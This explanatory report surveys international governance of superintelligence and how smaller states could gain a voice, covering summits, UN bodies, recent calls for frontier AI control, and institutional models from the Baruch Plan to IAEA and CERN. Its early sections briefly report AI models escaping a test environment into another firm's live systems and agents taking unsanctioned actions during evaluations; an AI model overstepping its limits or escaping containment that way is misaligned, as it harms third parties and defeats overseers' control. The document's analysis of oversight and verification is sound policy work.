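# International cooperation on governing superintelligence, and how smaller states could have a voice

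## What does governing superintelligence internationally mean, and who would have a say?

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. Nobody has built it, and researchers disagree about whether and when anyone will. Governing it internationally would mean that states create shared rules and institutions to decide together how companies and governments may develop it and how to check that they comply. A few companies in the United States and China build the systems that come closest, but superintelligence would also affect some 190 other states.

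Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower threshold than superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, define it as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. They think superintelligence may follow soon after, because AI that can do AI research could speed up its own improvement. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so which models qualify changes as AI improves. Compute is the processing power, mainly from specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI. Since September 2026 the White House has also used "super intelligence" more loosely, as a name for AI in general.

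### Why governments are paying attention now

The recent evidence that most worries governments is about hacking. In *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe a controlled test of GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download. The model built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by reverse-engineering security fixes that had not yet reached users. They also report that the amount of computing capacity added worldwide for AI doubles every nine months.

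In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its most capable models had escaped a test environment the company believed was sealed and reached the live systems of another firm, Hugging Face. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) objects to headlines about models "going rogue", because people had reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the environment. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, also recorded nineteen cases of AI agents taking unsanctioned action across ten evaluation runs, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026).

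In these cases, capable systems that fell short of superintelligence did damage, or nearly did, while the people in charge of them were still learning how to contain them.

### Whether national rules are enough

A government can regulate the companies on its territory, but most governments have no frontier developer there. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. A developer's choices about training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can produce it, and users can then produce it wherever the model is available. The country where the harm occurs can neither license nor tax the developer. Espionage also crosses borders. In a campaign that the American company Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a group that the company linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding agent against roughly thirty organisations, and the AI did an estimated 80 to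 90 percent of the tactical work.

The other argument for international rules concerns racing. Rendall and colleagues assume that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. A state that slows down to do the safety work therefore risks letting a less careful rival overtake it. Some strategists expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on all other states. A government that believes this may accept a serious chance of losing control of the technology rather than come second.

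Even if no developer is malicious, the chance that at least one builds an unsafe system rises with the number of developers. If five developers each judge independently whether a system is safe to build, and each has a one in ten chance of wrongly deciding that it is, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. With ten developers it is 65 percent. Theorists call this problem, in which the least cautious actor decides for everyone, the unilateralist's curse. Real developers watch one another and share evidence, so their errors are not independent and the true figures would differ, but a country still cannot protect itself just by being careful.

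Several groups of critics doubt, for different reasons, that global agreement is the answer. One group wants the United States or a coalition of democracies to take the lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would give Washington time to slow down at the critical moment and work on safety, and then to build an international regime from a position of strength. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Compute Coalition* that democracies should pull ahead together in AI infrastructure while they still can. Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes China would submit without striking first, and that Washington would spend its lead on safety. They see little sign that the current administration would do so.

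Other critics doubt the assumptions behind the race. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from superintelligence, in which case a country could survive coming second. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, concludes that people associated with the United States have constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is sprinting to superintelligence. If that is right, a country could slow down alone and lose less than it fears. Rendall and colleagues largely agree about China, but they warn that Beijing may start racing if it comes to believe the American story.

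There is also a case for domestic measures. Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues examine, says that international instruments cannot bind a US government that treats control over its AI industry as a strategic imperative. He thinks other states should concentrate on how people and firms deploy AI. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the AI-run attacks seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords, so ordinary security work would have stopped many of them.

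This is persuasive for hacking and similar harms, and a country that waits for a treaty before fixing its hospitals' software is making a mistake. But existing national law is thin. Across twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, Schwab and colleagues found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions are in binding law, and that none of those jurisdictions outside the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. More importantly, resilience works against harms that a society can absorb and then repair. The case for international control rests on the possibility of a harm from which a society could not recover, such as a system that escapes human control altogether. People who think that possibility is remote tend to find national measures sufficient.

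### Which states can act

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs and production data to estimate where AI chips end up. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), is the standard compilation of data on models and researchers.

| Measure | United States | China | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI compute since 2022, by final location (Epoch AI) | 72% | about 10% | about 18% in total |
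| Notable models in 2025 (Stanford HAI) | 50 | 30 | South Korea 5; Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom 1 each |
| AI authors and inventors in 2025 (Stanford HAI) | 220,520 | not covered | India 50,460; Germany 48,520; United Kingdom 34,370 |

Woodward and Rogoyski put the American and Chinese share of frontier computing power higher, at about 90 percent. They count computing power by who controls it rather than where it is located, which may explain part of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own 71 percent of the world total. This concentration is unlikely to ease soon. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) projects that the American share of power capacity at identifiable AI data centres will rise from 67 percent in 2024 to 73 percent in 2030, with the ten largest national markets together holding 93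 percent.

Compute alone does not determine how well a country does in AI. China has about a seventh as much as the United States, yet the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percent in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). South Korea, with far fewer resources, had eight notable models in 2025, against 59 American and 35 Chinese, according to its government's more recent count, cited in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Talent is spread more widely than hardware. Switzerland and Singapore each have about 110 AI authors and inventors per 100,000 inhabitants, compared with 65 in the United States.

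A state can also be indispensable without being in charge. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes where firms have their headquarters from where production happens. Swiss companies hold nine recorded positions in the supply chain, but Switzerland hosts only one. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while Vietnam hosts four. Liu and Turobov caution that neither kind of link by itself establishes that the government controls anything.

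In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that companies and public bodies in countries allied to the United States lost access overnight and had no redress under their contracts. They call the United States and China "producer states" and everyone else, to varying degrees, "dependent states".

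Writers on AI usually distinguish middle powers from the other states below the two superpowers, the United States and China. Middle powers cannot match either superpower in frontier AI but have notable wealth, technology, markets or diplomatic weight. Japan and South Korea easily qualify, if only because American firms depend on their chip-making supplies. A small state, such as Barbados, has little AI industry, little economic leverage and few officials to spare for AI diplomacy. "Smaller states" here covers both groups, meaning every state except the two superpowers.

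Writers disagree about which states count as middle powers. Leicht reserves the term for the most advanced economies outside the two leaders. Schwab and colleagues reject that test because it leaves out Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in their sample. They ask instead whether a jurisdiction hosts a frontier developer and, if not, whether its market, regional influence or rules still give it some leverage over the companies. France and Canada are hard to classify because both have companies that train general-purpose models, Mistral and Cohere, but as of July 2026 neither company had crossed the frontier threshold on estimated training compute. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a division based on hardware, with a "Compute North" that can develop AI, a "Compute South"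 that can mainly run it, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity.

### Four levels of cooperation

Proposals for cooperation differ in how much freedom states would give up. Dialogue requires the least, because nobody has to change what they build. Governments exchange views about risks and may set up an incident channel, an agreed line for warning one another of serious AI accidents or misuse.

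With common standards and testing, states agree on what counts as dangerous, how to measure it and whose results to trust. In July 2026 the British and American testing institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, within a week of its release. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company network, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. Such shared measurements give governments the same facts but do not oblige anyone to act.

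A verified treaty does create obligations. It might rest on a compute threshold, the number of operations above which a rule applies to a training run. California's Senate Bill 53, for instance, sets its threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶ operations. The parties would verify each other's compliance, for example by inspecting data centres. Rendall and colleagues warn that states may refuse the monitoring that a credible treaty needs, and that better algorithms will eventually let developers reach dangerous capabilities on ordinary hardware, beneath any fixed threshold. A non-party state, one that has not joined the treaty, could also host a training run that the treaty forbids.

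The most ambitious form of cooperation is a joint project, in which several states own or oversee a single AI development effort, perhaps the only one they allow. The idea comes from the Acheson-Lilienthal and Baruch plans of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, which were never implemented. Joint safety research is hard to place on this scale because it requires real collaboration but no limits. Rendall and colleagues think it might succeed even if everything more ambitious fails.

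The harm from exclusion rises with each level. A state left out of a dialogue misses only the discussion, but the members of a joint project may gain a decisive strategic advantage over states outside it.

### What a voice consists of

Voice is a state's ability to influence a decision. A seat lets the state attend the meetings, a vote counts towards the result, and a veto can stop the decision. Information means knowing what the decision-makers know, and expertise means having people who can judge it. Leverage is control over something that others need.

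Existing bodies already grant participation, influence over rules and power to act separately. Cameroon and Ghana joined the Council of Europe's committee on AI as observers in 2025, after negotiators had fixed the text of its AI treaty, so they could take part but could not change the text. Schwab and colleagues found that governments had set up almost every AI evaluation body in their sample without the power to act on its findings.

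To illustrate the combinations, suppose a council of 24 states licenses very large training runs. Approval takes 16 votes, including those of the United States and China. An American company applies to train a model using 10²⁸ operations, a hundred times California's threshold.

Barbados holds a rotating seat and a full vote. Its delegation receives a forty-page summary on Monday for a ballot on Thursday. It has nobody who can assess the safety evidence, so in practice it will choose which larger country to believe. The United Kingdom has no seat on the council that year. British officials tested the company's previous model and know more about the risks than most members do, but they can only hope that a voting member repeats their warnings. Singapore has no right to see the full file, although it has plenty of researchers who could assess it.

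China can veto the run, but the company has shown Beijing none of its internal results, so a veto would rest on suspicion. Brookings recommends supermajority voting for a coalition of middle powers so that no single member can dominate or hold out. A superpower veto gives up that protection. Taiwan has no seat, and its leverage is clumsy because the chips for this run are already in an American data centre. Refusing to supply more would affect the next run, and the government would first have to persuade a private company to cooperate.

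Now suppose the count is 15 to 8 in favour, with both superpowers voting yes and only Barbados still to vote. The company needs 16 votes to start the training, so the decision rests with Barbados, whose delegation has the forty-page summary.

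## What have groups of governments agreed so far, and who took part?

No council like the one in that example exists. Since 2023 governments have signed declarations, set up two United Nations bodies without enforcement powers, and asked one another for something stronger. The declarations state what their signatories intend but are not legally binding, though a state that ignores one risks embarrassment. The one binding multilateral treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's convention of 2024, deals mainly with human rights and democracy and does not limit how capable a model may become.

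### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

In November 2023 the British government hosted 27 other countries, the EU, and some companies and researchers at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. All 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration in which they warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models but accepted no obligations. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda took part, but no Caribbean or Pacific island country did. On the second day a smaller group of governments, without China, met the leading AI companies to discuss testing models before release.

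South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, 27 governments and the EU agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards. They also agreed to make their safety tests compatible. Governments were given no task this specific at the other summits in the series. China attended but did not sign.

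At the Paris summit in February 2025, France broadened the agenda and invited more participants. More than a hundred countries took part, and about sixty, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States refused to sign, warning that regulation could hold back innovation. Britain also refused, because it thought the text was vague about global governance and weak on national security.

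The fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, was the first in a developing country and drew tens of thousands of people. The Daily Tribune's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* reports that 86 countries signed the declaration, again including both superpowers. The day before its release, Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The United States could still sign because the declaration contains only voluntary initiatives, which don't amount to global governance.

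Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, took the American signature as evidence that AI companies approve of the agenda. That inference is a little hasty, because the summits had also moved from extreme risks to jobs, energy use and development, and governments with such different concerns tend to agree on generalities. But Kak is right that the text contains little. Of the four summit texts, the two that both superpowers signed set no task that an outsider could later check.

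Small states benefited from no longer depending on a British invitation at New Delhi, as they had at Bletchley, but it is less clear that they gained influence over the declaration's wording. India delayed the declaration by a day to collect more signatures, which suggests that the last governments to join endorsed a finished text.

### The two United Nations bodies

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, created two permanent bodies through resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and governments can discuss it at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both bodies deal only with civilian AI.

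The Panel has forty experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Candidates respond to an open call, the Secretary-General recommends a list, and the General Assembly appoints the members. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, so Americans and Chinese can hold at most four of the forty places between them. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the first list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

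The Panel reviews existing research and writes an annual report, which may inform policy but not prescribe it. It cannot demand a company's internal test results, examine an unreleased model or inspect a data centre. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the Security Council that the Panel gives all countries the same evidence to work from, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). This is valuable for a government with no AI specialists of its own. But the quality of the evidence depends on what developers and testing institutes choose to publish, and they may not publish the most important facts about a new model.

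The Dialogue first met in Geneva over two days in July 2026, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. Nearly 4,000 people took part, including ministers, company staff and campaigners. In his opening speech, included in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, Guterres said that every country had a seat at the table for the first time. But the co-chair from El Salvador cautioned delegates that countries need skills, infrastructure, money and institutions, as well as a place in the room, to participate effectively.

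The resolution describes the Dialogue as a platform for discussing cooperation and sharing good practice, and does not give delegates the power to adopt rules. The Estonian co-chair said the aim was to understand differences and look for areas of agreement rather than to eliminate disagreement. At the first meeting, the Panel's co-chairs presented their first report. Guterres drew on it to warn about the speed of AI development, the concentration of computing power and talent, and the difficulty of telling truth from fabrication.

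At the meeting, Guterres also called for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of verifying risks. He asked companies to test any system children can access before deploying it, prevent it from producing sexual images of children, and connect children in distress to human help. More than twenty states had nominated centres for a UN-supported network to train officials and researchers. He also promised to send the General Assembly recommendations for a global AI fund.

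The most concrete product was an improved online directory that UN agencies launched to list the help they offer, including training and fellowships. In the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, UNESCO's representative reported that the agencies had counted 623 capacity-building initiatives across 66 UN entities, and that only 87 of the initiatives involved more than one entity. A ministry with two people working on AI will probably find a single directory useful, but they will still have to work out which of several hundred uncoordinated offers are worth their time.

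### China's proposal for a world AI organisation

China has supported the UN bodies and also proposed a body of its own. In October 2023, two weeks before Bletchley, Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative. Its central principle is that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or political system. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, with more than 140 co-sponsors.

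Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 and suggested the city as its headquarters. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Alongside the proposal, China published an action plan that covers shared infrastructure, open-source models, training and technical standards, with the UN as the main channel for governance.

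Many governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America found this offer more attractive than a discussion of catastrophic risk, because it promised things they lack. It was much less specific about restraint. Li did not propose a limit on frontier training or a way for foreign inspectors to check Chinese laboratories. An organisation headquartered in Shanghai would also give Beijing obvious advantages in setting the agenda.

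Three days before Li spoke, the United States had released its AI Action Plan, which included a policy of countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies and offered friendly countries complete packages of American chips, models and software as an alternative. Both superpowers were therefore offering other states access to AI, China through a multilateral organisation and the United States through exports. By the following summer, Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) described the two as moving further apart.

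### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Smaller states made their most ambitious joint request without either superpower. On 21 September 2026 Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, launched an appeal prompted partly by AI systems that had got around testing safeguards and broken into real computer systems. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains three requests:

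1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in all regions can get scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states" when models cross capability thresholds.

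The last request matters most, because no existing body sets standards, verifies compliance and convenes states for frontier AI. Standards would specify what a safety test must cover. Verification would give governments such as Kenya's or Estonia's more than a company's word that it had run the test. With the power to convene, the body could call states together after a dangerous advance, so that each government wouldn't have to learn about it from the news.

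The wording is cautious. The signatories ask UN members only to "explore" founding an institution. Enabling verification could mean employing inspectors or just publishing methods that states may use if they wish. The power to convene states also does not include the power to order a company to stop.

Another difficulty with capability thresholds is that they can be applied only once a model exists. A regulator can apply a compute threshold before training begins, but someone has to test the model to find out whether it can, for instance, break into a well-defended network without help. The first request has a similar gap, since testing before deployment comes too late if a model causes harm while its developer is still training it or using it internally. In the July escape from OpenAI's test environment, for example, the models reached another company's systems during testing.

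The launch list had 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Eleven of the countries are European: Norway, Finland, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands and Spain. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. No leader from Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia or the Pacific islands was on the list. The appeal remained open to other leaders, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported that 21 countries and the Commission had signed by the next day.

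Stanciuc also listed the largest absentees: the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, nevertheless said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, a group of large economies.

None of the launch countries hosts a frontier developer, so the signatories were in effect asking other governments to accept controls. That limits what the appeal can achieve by itself, but it put the idea of a verifying institution on record with support from five continents, and other governments soon cited it.

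### The Paris Call

Among other places, they cited it in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November 2026. Companies signed the call alongside governments. The published lists of signatories differ because the organisers kept accepting endorsements. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, together with ten companies and four civil-society signatories. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, leaving out Japan's Sakana AI.

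Five of those nine states had also signed the Norwegian-Finnish appeal at its launch. Britain, France and Japan, three of the main countries missing from that appeal, signed this time. The United States, China and India still had not signed, and neither had any country in Latin America or the Caribbean. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, did take part in the discussion. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google and Meta did not.

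The signatories made commitments in three areas. They will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and publish the non-sensitive results in a public repository, using a standard format. Developers will disclose what their models can do and any risks they know of, and will maintain a way to shut models down, including during training and internal use. Governments and companies will share warnings of serious incidents, and governments will offer confidential channels to whistleblowers.

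The French AI safety group CeSIA responded that the Call is too weak. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, points out that it contains no shared risk limits, two and a half years after the Seoul signatories promised to develop them. Under the Call, developers have to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and governments promise to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with incident reports. The Call sets no deadlines or penalties, and nobody is responsible for checking whether signatories comply.

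The companies also promise strict compliance with the safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. For the most capable American models, that authority is mainly the US government, which did not sign. The Canadian version calls for urgent results on transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification to that list, but no version sets out how verification would work between states.

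CeSIA is right about enforcement, since the Call gives Sierra Leone no way to compel a company to keep its word. But the Call contains more than the New Delhi declaration. The promise of a shutdown mechanism applies inside the laboratory, while the request for testing before deployment does not. Outsiders will be able to check whether the public repository appears and whether OpenAI's results are in the same format as Mistral's. A small state could use such a repository without testing anything itself. The signatories also recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders, which matters most to countries that import all their AI.

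| Forum | Participants | Legal force | Verification | Role of small states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | None | None | Few invitations |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 governments and the EU, without China | None | Plan for compatible safety tests | Few invitations |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | About 60 signatories, including China but not the US or UK | None | None | Could attend and sign |
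| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries, including the US and China | None | None | Could attend and sign |
| UN Scientific Panel | 40 experts in a personal capacity | Advisory | None; reviews existing research | Equal vote on appointments |
| UN Global Dialogue, July 2026 | Open to all 193 UN members and to other groups | Discussion only | None | A seat; El Salvador was co-chair |
| Call for Control, 21 September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission | None | Requests an institution to enable it | Can sign; would gain access to evaluation |
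| Paris Call, as of 10 November 2026 | 9 states and 9 companies | None | Outside evaluation "where appropriate" | Can sign and use published results |

### Guterres's one-year deadline

On 23 November 2026, at the close of an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres asked UN member states to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another. He suggested that countries start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

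Most of this was already in the Norwegian-Finnish appeal. The date was new, and this time the request came from someone who speaks for the whole UN membership. Guterres did not say whether the framework should be a treaty, who would carry out the oversight, or what would happen if the superpowers stayed away. He repeated the request to the Security Council the next day and added that the countries with the greatest AI capabilities carry the greatest responsibility. Two of those countries, the United States and China, are permanent members of the Council and can veto its resolutions.

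A Secretary-General can propose a framework, but only states can negotiate and adopt one. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, according to The Munich Eye's *Antonio Guterres urges AI risk framework within a year at Barbados summit*, so he will not be there to press them. His successor can raise the matter in 2027, when the next AI summit meets in Geneva and the Dialogue reconvenes in New York.

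The UN's recent record gives some idea of how quickly its members reach such agreements. In September 2024 they agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create the scientific panel and the Dialogue. They took another eleven months to settle the terms of the two bodies, which cannot inspect anything or bind anyone, and the Dialogue did not meet until almost a year after that. Guterres has given members twelve months for a framework with independent oversight.

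## Which international institutions have been proposed, and who would decide in them?

Guterres did not say which body should provide the oversight he asked for, but researchers have proposed several. Most copy an existing organisation, such as the nuclear inspectorate, the aviation safety agency, a physics laboratory or a satellite operator. The proposals differ on who would vote, who would pay and who would hold the model weights. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model. Much of the argument about these designs repeats one that governments had in 1946 about the atomic bomb.

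### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, which had twelve member states. Under his plan, an International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could lead to a bomb, and would license and inspect the rest. Only the Authority would be allowed to do research on atomic explosives, because Baruch thought it could recognise misuse only if it led the world in atomic knowledge. He also wanted it to distribute its plants and stockpiles around the world (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946).

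International ownership would have made inspection much easier. If only the Authority could run enrichment plants, any plant in national hands would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out what it was for. This idea came from a report by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal three months earlier. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), an American think tank, Baruch's main addition was automatic punishment.

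The five permanent members of the Security Council could normally veto any penalty, but Baruch wanted an exception: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements." He estimated that a country could build a bomb within twelve months of seizing one of the Authority's plants, which left little time for debate.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban nuclear weapons and only then consider how to enforce the ban, according to OSTI, the US energy department's scientific information office. Under the American plan, by contrast, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the controls were working. Gromyko also refused to give up the veto.

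The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* summarises cables from Stalin's files which show that Moscow did soften its position slightly. In October a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet delegation appeared to oppose all verification. In November Stalin approved a call for permanent inspection bodies, but he wanted them within the Security Council system, where he had a veto.

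The Commission adopted the American principles on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946) reported Gromyko's objection that the plan violated the UN Charter in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. The vote had no effect because the Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council.

Better drafting would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. In August 1945, Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb. According to the Carnegie Endowment, prominent American officials had come to think that the United States should keep its nuclear monopoly. General Leslie Groves, who had led the wartime bomb project, expected the Soviets to need another one or two decades to build a bomb, but they tested one in 1949. Forty years after the negotiations, Gromyko concluded that neither Stalin nor President Truman would have given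 up the weapon.

### An inspectorate on the nuclear model

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957, has a much smaller role than Baruch's Authority. States own their nuclear plants, and the agency checks that they do not divert material to weapons. Members pay contributions based largely on their wealth. Each of the 35 states on its board has one vote, and ten seats go to the countries that the outgoing board considers most advanced in nuclear technology. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) notes that the agency can refer a violation to the Security Council but cannot punish it. Any punishment by the Council is therefore still subject to the veto that Baruch wanted to remove.

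For AI, the equivalent of a nuclear plant is a large data centre. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) raises the possibility of international inspections to find and check them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a treaty body that could inspect in every member state. It also cites the researcher Haydn Belfield's proposal for a Secure Chips Agreement, under which countries would get access to the most advanced AI chips in return for accepting oversight of large training runs. Companies would keep their model weights, so such an inspectorate would gain little power of its own.

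The more serious objection is that an inspectorate without the United States and China could inspect less than a fifth of the world's AI compute, and perhaps no frontier training runs at all. The Non-Proliferation Treaty can work without requiring the five nuclear powers it recognises to open their weapons programmes to inspection, because its main purpose is to stop other countries from getting the bomb. With AI, the most dangerous activity is in the leading states themselves.

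Supporters of a chip agreement reply that countries will accept inspection if refusing it means losing access to chips. That threat would work on most governments, but inspectors have the least reason to visit the countries most likely to give in. The threat would not work on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, and it becomes weaker against China as Chinese factories improve.

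Trager and colleagues also note that the IAEA was easier to run because the nuclear powers shared an interest in keeping the bomb from everyone else, whereas the leading AI states are mainly concerned about each other. These states would worry about espionage too, since some countries are believed to have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets.

As Rendall and colleagues point out, inspectors would also find AI harder to count than planes or missiles, and tests of its capabilities are imprecise. Inspectors can count chips, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a given standard falls about threefold each year. At that rate, training a model to the same standard two years later would take about a ninth of the computation, so inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller data centres.

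### Certifying national regulators

Trager and colleagues prefer that national regulators inspect companies and that an International AI Organization check the regulators. Aviation already works similarly. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits how well each country enforces them, but only governments can ground an airline. For example, if American officials find that a country falls short of the standards, they can stop its airlines from flying to the United States.

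In one version of the AI scheme, a country would get its certificate by requiring licences for any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, the company that trains it, and any data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. Certified countries would refuse to import products that relied on AI from an uncertified country, and they could also stop selling it advanced chips.

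Trager and colleagues suggest making these trade rules a condition of certification. Punishing an offender usually takes political will, and each government hopes that another will do it. Under this condition, the penalty would already be in national law, and a government would have to act to prevent it. They admit that countries would be harder to sign up to this stricter version, and that if one large market left, others might follow.

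The proposed board would include technical experts, civil society, and states both with and without frontier companies. It might reserve seats as the IAEA does, so that its membership would change as countries' AI industries grew or declined. Trager and colleagues do not settle on a voting rule, but they discuss weighting votes by national income, permanent seats and consensus, which in practice tends to favour powerful states. They accept that some unfairness may be necessary to get those states to join. A group of like-minded countries would pay to set the organisation up.

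Companies would keep their model weights and trade secrets, under the supervision of their home regulators, because an international staff with access to every leading laboratory could leak dangerous methods. In return for complying, countries would get access to one another's markets, and the organisation or a sister body would help share safe AI technology.

The most useful part for a small state is an inspection service. If Barbados had a data centre but nobody qualified to oversee it, it could ask the organisation to monitor the operator and would only have to impose any penalties itself. Aviation offers a precedent. After auditors found problems in Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials. An outside inspection is also more credible than a government's assurance about its own companies. Hans Blix, a former head of the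 IAEA, compared outside inspection to the certificate in a lift, which would reassure nobody if the building's owner had signed it.

Certification would concentrate little power, because rival companies would continue to develop AI under separate governments. It would also cope better than an inspectorate if the superpowers stayed out, since a smaller group could start without them and use access to its markets to draw them in. But if the United States didn't join, members would have to ban products that used American AI, which includes most of the best systems. Governments that lost access to Anthropic's models overnight in June 2026 know roughly how disruptive that would be. The EU might be able to threaten such a ban, but a small state could not.

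The scheme also covers only civilian AI. Trager and colleagues chose this limit because they thought military arms control would take longer, and in 2023 they could reasonably expect the most serious risks to appear first in private companies. A government could therefore build superintelligence in a military programme without breaking the rules.

### One laboratory for the world

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the usual model for shared research. Its member states contribute in proportion to national income, have one vote each on its council, and share the results. Proposals for a "CERN for AI" range from a well-equipped public research centre to the only place where anyone may build advanced AI. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose the latter in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*.

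Their treaty would ban training runs above a limit everywhere except in MAGIC's own laboratory. They suggested a limit of 10²⁴ operations and expected to lower it as methods improved. Cloud companies, which already measure customers' use of computing power, would block larger runs, and member states would verify one another's enforcement. Members would also track advanced chips and refuse to export them to countries that stayed outside the treaty or broke its rules.

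The laboratory would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and try to build equally capable ones that researchers could prove safe. If they succeeded, they would gradually increase capabilities; otherwise they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The computers would have no internet connection, and staff who revealed secrets could go to prison. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral location such as Singapore, which has good relations with both superpowers.

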